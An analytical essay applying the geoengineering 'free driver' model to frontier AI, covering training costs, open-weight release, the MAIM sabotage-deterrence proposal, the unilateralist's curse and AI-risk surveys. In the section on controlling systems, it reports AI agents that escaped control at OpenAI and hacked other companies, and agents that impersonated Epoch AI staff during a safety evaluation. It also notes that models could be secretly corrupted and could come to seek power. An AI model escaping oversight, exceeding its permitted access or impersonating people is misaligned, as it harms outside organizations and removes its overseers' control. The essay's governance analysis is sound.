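ARIA suggests starting with shared research principles, more scientific expertise in more countries and better monitoring. The agency is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate, so it has an interest in concluding that research helps. But the case for monitoring does not depend on that interest. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), by the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that led the ARIA-funded project, points out that both supporters and opponents benefit from knowing who is doing what in the atmosphere.

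In one of the think tank's four scenarios, set in 2036, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. Independent monitoring could settle the dispute before the accuser retaliated against a programme that did not exist. If the programme was real, monitoring would give other governments time to respond while the programme was still small and safe to stop, but they would have to be willing and able to stop it.

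## Can one developer impose advanced AI on everyone?

Frontier AI only partly fits the free-driver model. A leading developer already spends more each year than cooling the planet by 1 °C would cost, but it hopes to earn the money back. Governments can keep some effects of a foreign model out of their countries, but not the most dangerous ones. The ability to withdraw a model depends mainly on whether its developer has let other people copy it.

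### What does a frontier model cost?

Developers usually don't disclose how much computing their models require, since the figure would help competitors. But in December 2026, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

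Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million if an AI chip rents for $2 an hour. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the computation would take about 69 million chip-hours. At Smith's price, $140 million would pay for roughly three days of cooling the planet by 1 °C.

The very strongest models may have cost more, since "most" of the Claude models could leave out the few most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

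But even an expensive training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the money goes on experiments and on running models for customers. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $140 million about every 31 hours and would spend almost $40 billion in a year, more than twice Smith's estimate for 1 °C of cooling.

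Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent improvements to better algorithms, not just more computing, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, much of the expense lies in finding out how to train a better model, and someone who already knew how could do it for far less.

Few actors can afford to try to develop advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn enough to compete if they choose. The American and Chinese governments could also pay, as could a few Chinese companies. That makes about a dozen actors, close to the number of countries (ten) that Horton and colleagues think could build a geoengineering fleet.

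Money may not be enough, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But a site with 100,000 chips like the H100 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A shortage of chips therefore probably limits the number of experiments a Chinese developer can run more than its ability to train one good model.

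The list also differs from Horton and colleagues', which consists of sovereign states. Seven of the dozen here are American companies, which must obey American law, so the US government could stop all seven if it wanted to.

### How can building it cost less than nothing?

A government that cools the planet gets no revenue from doing so. An AI developer sells access to its models, so what matters for its decision is the net cost, meaning what it spends minus what it earns. If $R$ is the revenue, $C$ the cost, $H$ the expected harm to the whole world and $s$ the share of that harm the developer would bear, its expected gain is

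$$G=R-C-sH.$$

Suppose a model costs $40 billion to develop and run, brings in $60 billion, and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. If the developer went bankrupt after losing $50 billion, it would bear 0.5% of the damage, an expected loss of $0.5 billion. It would therefore expect to gain $19.5 billion.

The project could still leave the world as a whole worse off. If customers valued the model at $50 billion more than they paid for it, the total benefit, including the developer's profit, would be $70 billion, which is $30 billion less than the expected harm. If the chance of the accident were 0.5%, the same project would leave the world $20 billion better off on average. Profit therefore doesn't make the developer's decision wrong, but the developer would make the same decision whether the project helped or harmed the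 world overall.

A profit could also push a developer beyond the level of AI it would itself prefer. In Weitzman's model, the free driver stops at its preferred level because any more cooling would hurt it and bring nothing in return. Suppose instead that each extra unit of capability earned the developer a profit of $m$, measured on the same scale as its losses. Each unit beyond its preferred level would cost it $\lambda$, so it would keep going as long as

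$$m>\lambda.$$

A developer could therefore sincerely want slower progress and still keep building. Kaplan writes that humanity must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and is keen to work with other developers on shared measures to control the pace of frontier development. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. The motive could be profit, but fear of falling behind a rival could have the same effect.

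Some of these profits have also yet to be made. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on an Epoch AI article that investors have allowed AI companies to make significant losses while they develop the technology. Investors accept these losses because they expect profits later. If they lost confidence, a developer might have to slow down, whereas a government cooling the planet would only need to keep funding the work from its budget.

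### How soon can others follow?

Lehr was commenting on *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, in which Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

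Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another. All of these estimates show costs falling fast, but none gives a reliable rate for a particular task.

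These figures cover the cost of running a model, which matters to its users. An actor that wants to build its own has to pay for training. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. If that pace continues, an actor with a budget of $b$ can match a model that costs $C$ today after

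$$t=2\log_{10}\frac{C}{b}\ \text{years}.$$

An organization with $1.4 million could therefore match a $140 million model after four years. It would also need to know the methods, and the developer could lengthen the wait by keeping them secret.

This growing group of followers has no close parallel in geoengineering. Few companies can build the aircraft, so the list of capable countries changes slowly. In AI, only about a dozen actors can afford to reach the frontier, but the number that can reach any fixed point behind it keeps growing. Adding actors can raise the highest preference among those able to act, but never lower it.

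backslashN worries that the followers are closer than many people thought. One proposal for controlling AI, known as Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that authorities would monitor every computing cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. If a near-frontier model needs no more than 10²⁶ operations, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. The conclusion is reasonable, although it is less urgent if the most dangerous models are the ones that needed more.

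### Which effects can a country keep out?

A government can keep most of its people from using a foreign AI service, but it can't keep out the cooling caused by solar geoengineering elsewhere. It can block the service's website, forbid local companies to buy it and keep it out of schools and hospitals. Some people will get around the block, but most won't bother.

Blocking works less well when the harm does not depend on local people using the product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. If Australia had banned ChatGPT, people elsewhere could still have read the accusation. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gave bad advice, the local government could act against the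 company, but the law does not settle whether the American developer would also be responsible.

If a country keeps AI out while others use it, its exporters may face competitors with lower costs, and its army may face better-equipped rivals. These effects are hard to escape, but they depend on many other people deciding to use AI, not just on one developer building it.

Dangerous capabilities fit the free-driver model more closely. Ho and colleagues warn that criminals could use advanced AI to create cyberweapons or dangerous chemicals and use them anywhere in the world. A hacker with access to a capable model in just one country could attack computers in all the others. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that a country can manage the risks through its own regulation, even within its borders.

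A system that its developer could not control would be even harder to keep out. Several smaller failures of control happened in 2026. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. One of the companies involved was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have reason to stress the worst details, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident.

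In a milder incident in October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not access any private data.

Neither Hugging Face nor Epoch AI had agreed to these risks. The incidents are good evidence that failures at one organization can harm others that have no say in its decisions. They are much weaker evidence that one developer could harm everyone, because the agents affected a limited number of organizations and people were able to shut them down. A future system might be more capable and harder to stop, but people disagree about how likely that is.

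### What can a developer take back?

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and customers use them over the internet. The developer can fix a hosted model, restrict who uses it or switch it off. The developer's own government can force it to do these things, but other countries cannot. In this respect the developer is like Weitzman's free driver.

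Some effects of a hosted model remain after its developer switches it off. Hackers would keep whatever they had stolen with its help, and rival developers would know that such a model was possible. If thieves had copied its weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves), the developer would no longer control every copy.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control deliberately. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes far more expensive equipment, but anyone can keep a copy until they can buy or rent that equipment. Mistral could remove the model from its own site, but it could not delete other people's copies or force those people to install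 a correction. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

Published weights, unlike sulfur droplets, do not wear out. If $x_s$ is the capability of the best model that anyone releases openly in year $s$, the best openly available model in year $t$ has a capability of

$$y_t=\max_{s\le t}x_s.$$

As in the free-driver result, one developer is enough to raise the level, but here nobody can lower it again. Open release is probably the developer action that best fits the free-driver model, but the model applies only when a release goes beyond what is already available. If Large 4 was no more capable than earlier open models, publishing it added little danger.

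Offering a model only as a hosted service may not keep its abilities out of circulation for long. In *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Test scores may overstate how well small models do in practice, but a developer that holds back its weights still mostly gains time, perhaps a year, for others to prepare defences.

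Open release is also a gob, in Weitzman's sense, because many people want it. The Southeast Asian company in Tran's example could not have built its chatbot so easily without an open model, and outside researchers can study such models in ways that a hosted service does not allow. But withholding weights is the easier mistake to correct, because a developer can publish them later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. The case for treating too much release as worse than too little is therefore stronger than the equivalent case for cooling, at least for models that might be very dangerous.

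### Could a rival threaten to sabotage the project?

Countries might prevent a dangerous project instead of trying to reverse it. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival use AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. The three called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

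*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate. A country could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally, the rival would expect an attack and hold back, so no sabotage would be needed.

MAIM is the nearest thing in AI to counter-geoengineering, and it relies on the same kind of veto as the game that Parker and colleagues describe. One country decides whether to build, and the other decides whether to respond. But the prize in AI could be so large that even a good chance of failure would not put the first country off. Suppose success is worth $V$, the attempt costs $C$, sabotage stops the project with probability $q$, and being sabotaged brings a further loss of $L$, such as ruined equipment or a wider conflict. The first country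 gains by going ahead if

$$q<\frac{V-C}{V+L}.$$

If success is worth $1,000 billion, the attempt costs $40 billion and failure brings no further loss, sabotage has to work more than 96% of the time to deter the first country. If successful sabotage would also cost that country another $1,000 billion, it only has to work more than 48% of the time. Deterrence therefore requires sabotage that is almost certain to work or the threat of a costly conflict.

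Many critics doubt that the threat is believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, an American research organization, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China can carry out the threat without nuclear weapons. A country probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over a training run unless it thought losing the contest would be just as bad.

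Some governments might think that one developer could impose advanced AI on everyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists the main premises of the mutual sabotage proposal. One is that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate the world. A government that believed this might take enormous risks to stop a rival. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the rival has to understand this too. If it sees AI as an ordinary industry, it may not realize that it is provoking an attack.

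It is also hard to see what a rival is doing. A country cannot hide a large geoengineering fleet, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot reliably observe each other's progress towards superintelligence. Outsiders can learn something from buildings, as Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows, but it is much harder to tell what a site is training or how good the algorithms are. McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, although many follow the company closely. A mistake of that size about a foreign military project could lead to an unnecessary attack or a missed warning.

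Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even a successful attack could delay AI but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre. As training becomes more efficient, a country could also spread the work over smaller sites that are harder to find. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this objection because it suggests that a near-frontier model already needs less computing power than many people assumed.

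Security will probably improve too. If developers use AI to fix weaknesses in their own software, cyberattacks may stop working, and a rival might have only missiles to threaten them with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this situation would be dangerously unstable. They add that countries preparing to sabotage one another might train AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more likely to seek power.

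The essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, which is too strong as a general claim. In a simple game where both sides know the payoffs and the threat is credible, holding back is an equilibrium, as it is for Parker and colleagues. The objection is more convincing when neither side knows how far the other has progressed or how it would respond.

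Supporters reply that countries may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable nations would probably threaten projects they saw as a danger to their survival, and that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into lasting deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly suggests that countries could deliberately make their projects more visible and easier to sabotage. Making projects more visible seems the better option, because a developer that left its systems open to a rival's hackers would also make its model weights easier to steal, and stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

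Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would do more good than harm, and they prefer international cooperation. They see some case for deterrence, because a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe and an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

Their caution seems right for large state projects, which a rival might be able to find and delay. Sabotage offers much less protection against a company that publishes its model's weights, because the attack would have to come before publication, when the company might look like any other software business. Aircraft could in principle neutralize sulfur droplets after a free driver had released them, but bombing the data centre that trained a model would not remove the copies people had already made around the world.

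## Why would one actor go ahead when others think it too dangerous?

A company might publish the weights of a powerful model after every rival with a similar model had decided that doing so was too dangerous. It might have more to gain than they do, or less to lose, or it might think a disaster is less likely. A remedy that addresses one of these reasons may not address the others.

### A rule for deployment

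Let $g$ be what an actor gains by deploying a technology, $\ell$ what it would lose in a disaster, and $\hat p$ its own estimate of the chance of a disaster. If it considers only its own interests, it deploys when

$$g>\hat p\,\ell.$$

For society, let $B$ be everyone's combined gain, $D$ everyone's combined loss, and $p$ the best estimate of the risk that the evidence allows. Deployment is worthwhile when

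$$B>p\,D.$$

The developer in the earlier example expected a profit of $20 billion and could lose at most $50 billion, so it would accept any risk up to 40%. The world stood to gain $70 billion and lose $10 trillion, so it should accept no more than 0.7%.

That developer's gain and loss both differed from society's. The table changes one thing at a time, starting from a developer that shares all of the world's gains and losses. The real risk is 1% throughout.

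| Developer | Gain | Own loss | Its estimate of the risk | Highest risk it accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the world's gains and losses | $70 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 0.7% | Holds back |
| Leaves most of the harm to others | $70 billion | $50 billion | 1% | Any | Deploys |
| Takes $130 billion of business from rivals | $200 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 2% | Deploys |
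| Underestimates the risk | $70 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5% | 0.7% | Deploys |

Making developers pay for all the damage they cause would stop a developer that goes ahead because most of the harm falls on others, but not one that goes ahead because it underestimates the risk, since that developer already expects to bear the whole loss.

### Disagreement without mistakes

In Weitzman's model, the conflict comes entirely from differences in what nations want. A hot country and a cold one can accept the same forecasts and still want different amounts of cooling. In the five-nation example, E can have all its facts right and still go ahead. Better evidence of the harm to A would not change E's decision, because E does not count A's losses.

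AI could divide people in the same way. Suppose that success would add 30 years to everyone's life by speeding up medicine, while failure would kill everyone immediately. A person who would otherwise live another $T$ years, and who cares only about living as long as possible, should accept any chance of failure below

$$\frac{30}{T+30}.$$

The highest acceptable risk is 75% for someone with ten years left to live and 33% for someone with 60, even if they agree completely about what AI can do and how likely it is to fail. Using a more careful model, the economist Charles Jones similarly found in 2024 that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, as he recalls in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Anyone who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk.

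### The unilateralist's curse

Actors can also disagree when they all want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulfate particles. Each separately considers whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and cools the planet by almost 1 °C.

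Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens, so it happens more often than it should. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item was worth. The curse doesn't require any actor to be biased. If their estimates of the action's value scatter evenly around the truth, the average will be about right but the highest will be too high, and it will tend to be further off the more actors there are.

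Suppose that deploying a certain model would be a mistake, and that each of $N$ developers independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one deploys is

$$P=1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With ten developers and a 5% chance of error each, $P$ is 40%. If the ten voted instead, at least six would have to be wrong for a majority to approve the deployment. The probability of that is

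$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{10-k}\approx 0.000003,$$

or about three in a million.

The chance that somebody deploys rises to 64% with 20 actors and 99.4% with 100. This is a particular problem for AI because the number of organizations able to match any given model keeps growing. A bad decision therefore becomes more likely even if nobody becomes more careless.

The curse does little harm when the project is good. If deployment were safe and each of the ten had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would almost certainly go ahead. But giving each a veto would reverse the problem, with a 40% chance that at least one would block a safe model.

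Bostrom and colleagues also give real examples. In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In the 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Their decision resembles the open release of a model's weights, since one publisher was enough and nobody could take the information back.

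### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

The 40% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. In practice, they may use similar methods and rely on the same safety tests. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a flawed test misleads all ten, and that otherwise each errs independently about 3% of the time. Each developer still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the results for the group change considerably:

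| Source of the errors | At least one of ten deploys | A majority approves deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.0003% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 2% |
| Completely shared | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because developers who are wrong tend to be wrong together. But shared errors also remove most of the benefit of voting. With partly shared errors, a vote is 14 times safer than letting anyone act alone, compared with more than 100,000 times safer with independent errors.

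Sharing evidence helps more when the actors know different things. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve, and the project's net harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each actor then has a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial, and the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead is 82%. If the ten averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of going ahead would fall below 0.1%.

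### Should a lone optimist defer to the others?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the curse.

Discussing the evidence is the most obvious way to do this, but it may be too slow, or sharing the information may itself be dangerous. AI developers also have commercial reasons for keeping their methods secret.

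An actor can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, much as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. Its decision to deploy makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, so it should ask how likely it is to be right in that case. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and three developers assess it independently, each with 95% accuracy. If one judges the model safe, the chance that it is right is 95% based on its own assessment alone, but only 5% if the other two judge the model dangerous.

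Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this sort of calculation well in practice. A simpler approach is to follow existing law or a majority vote while continuing to argue for the minority view, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." But national laws may not be enough, because the country that judges the project most favourably may allow it.

The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. In AI, people who think the technology too dangerous are unlikely to found a company to build it, and some who join such companies later leave. A vote among frontier developers would therefore probably favour deployment too much, even if every developer voted honestly.

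The principle would not stop Weitzman's free driver, because deference works on actors who care about everyone and might be mistaken. E knows it wants 2.0 °C of cooling for its own benefit and is willing to impose it on the other four nations. Their objections give it no new information about its own interests.

Critics also doubt that unilateral action is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. Many advances came from people who defied majority opinion. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that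 past scholars were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, which would have made a bias towards acting alone a useful correction.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) agrees with the theory but thinks institutions often solve the problem. A researcher who is too optimistic about a possible malaria drug does little harm, because years of trials will reveal its side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to do the most damage where a disaster is unlikely but extreme, regulation is weak, or the technology is new. He thinks future AI meets all three conditions.

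That seems a better guide to AI than the historical record. Past mavericks succeeded with risks that humanity could survive and learn from, and nobody could have recorded an experiment that killed everyone. Armstrong's suggestion that most cities should be able to afford geoengineering is less convincing, because very few could at Smith's price.

### How far apart are estimates of AI risk?

The curse needs people to disagree about the danger, and in AI they disagree enormously. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected some public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe:

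- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher: 99.99%.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic: 10–25%.
- Elon Musk: around 20%.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field: 10–20%.
- Yann LeCun, founder of the AI company AMI Labs: much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. They vary partly because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control.

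Surveys that ask everyone the same question still find large differences of opinion. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so some must have given estimates far above the median.

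Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated in May and June the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their median estimate was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

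MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about a wider range of harms. Scribner reports that they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is much higher than the 1% above, but harm can be catastrophic without killing a tenth of humanity.

A mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), gives a calmer picture. 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. Asked what worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Some of the other 97% may still have thought the risk was serious, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey is more than two years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

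Different knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so explaining the ideas to everyone else might change fewer minds than this suggests.

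*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 test of whether discussion could bring the two sides together. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the questions that divided them. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

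Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. But the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The AI agents that escaped control at OpenAI in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so the two groups might disagree less today.

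This result suggests that sharing evidence may not bring developers to agreement. Suppose a deployment would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%. Even after weeks of good-faith discussion, the median sceptic would go ahead and the median worried participant would not. If both kinds of people run AI companies, the sceptics will decide what gets deployed.

### Wouldn't the developer die too?

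A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people who caused it. Unlike a company that goes bankrupt, they could not leave others to bear the harm, so they seem to have a strong reason to be careful.

This makes them more careful, but it does not make their interests the same as everyone else's. Each person would lose one life, while the gains from success could be very unequal. Suppose an average person would gain $50,000 from a new AI system and values staying alive at $10 million. That person should accept a risk of death of up to 0.5%. A founder who would gain $1 billion and values staying alive at $10 billion would accept up to 10%. The founder accepts more risk because the gain is 20,000 times larger, while the value placed on staying alive is only 1,000 times larger.

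A belief that the risk is small could explain why developers who share LeCun's view go ahead, but not every developer holds that belief. Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, puts the risk at 10–25%, which is higher than the median in most of these surveys. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). A senior Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

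These estimates usually cover AI as a whole, not one company's next model. A developer can believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its own model adds only 0.1 percentage points to that risk, or even reduces it by helping safety research. The deployment rule should count only the risk that the developer's own decision adds. This makes it easier for a worried person to justify continuing, but it also means many developers can more easily create a large risk together while each considers its own share negligible.

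An actor may also go ahead because the profits may arrive within a few years and the disaster decades later. To someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, a loss 20 years away counts for 38% as much as the same loss today. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, about half of the risk this century comes after 2050, by which time many of today's executives will have died. But discounting doesn't explain much about people like those Coxon describes, who fear a disaster within the decade.

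Rivalry may be a better explanation. A developer that expects a less careful rival to build the same thing may think that holding back would not save anyone, including itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this and finds that the actors most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to move first, if they trust their own safety work more than a rival's. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but in the curse the least worried actor goes ahead, whereas here it may be the most worried.

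### How much safety would self-interest pay for?

Jones calculated how much people should spend to reduce the risk from AI if they cared only about their own lives. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual economic output per head.

The amount worth spending also depends on how well the spending works. If $s$ is the share of income that people devote to safety, the best choice satisfies

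$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\,\delta\,v,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $\eta$ is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 1% for $\delta$, 0.01 for $\eta$ and 180 for $v$, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

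Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of economic output a year for ten years. He assumes a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's output on safety would eliminate a quarter of it, while no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Giving future generations some weight raised the main estimate to 29.5%.

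These figures make a strong case for spending more on safety, but a selfish developer would not necessarily do so. In Jones's model, everyone spends the same amount, so each person who gives up a dollar gets the protection that everybody's dollars buy. A single American who paid alone would get the benefit of one dollar instead of about 340 million.

A developer can do more about the risk than an ordinary citizen, because it controls its own model. But if it had 5,000 employees, counted only their lives and valued each at $10 million, it would pay at most $500 million to remove a 1% risk of extinction. Removing that risk would be worth $34 trillion to the American public. If the necessary safety work cost $1 billion, the developer would refuse to pay for it, even though the public benefit would be 34,000 times the cost. Jones concludes that AI companies impose "huge externalities" on everyone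 else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

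## Is AI better described by free driving, free riding or a race?

A developer that won't spend $1 billion on safety work worth $34 trillion to the public behaves much like a free rider. If it then releases a dangerous model that nobody else would have released, it behaves like a free driver. If it releases the model only because a rival was about to, it is in a race. Writers on AI often describe free riding and races, but nobody appears to have applied Weitzman's term "free driver" to AI in print, even though one careless deployment could affect everyone.

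### The case for free-riding

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Soon afterwards, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that goodwill would not be enough to achieve a pause.

Juvshik compares careless developers to passengers who ride a city's subway without paying. Careful AI development would benefit everyone, including companies that took no care themselves. A company that paused would lose ground to its rivals, which would still enjoy the benefits of safer AI. Juvshik also compares AI to climate change, because the risks of AI, like greenhouse gases, spread beyond the country they come from. If the United States regulated AI, China and Japan could carry on with their own programmes. Juvshik therefore wants rules that governments can enforce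 with heavy fines or the power to shut down experiments.

This argument combines two motives. A company is free-riding when it leaves safety research to others and benefits from the work they paid for. If it keeps training while a rival pauses, it may just be racing to win the rival's customers.

Free riding is also a good explanation for too little safety work but a poor one for too much AI, although Juvshik calls AI itself a public good. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that individual and group interests are usually easy to align when sellers can restrict something to people who pay and one person's use leaves no less for others. Hosted models come fairly close to meeting both conditions, so developers can charge for them. Developers cannot charge in the same way for preventing a disaster, because people who paid nothing would be just as safe.

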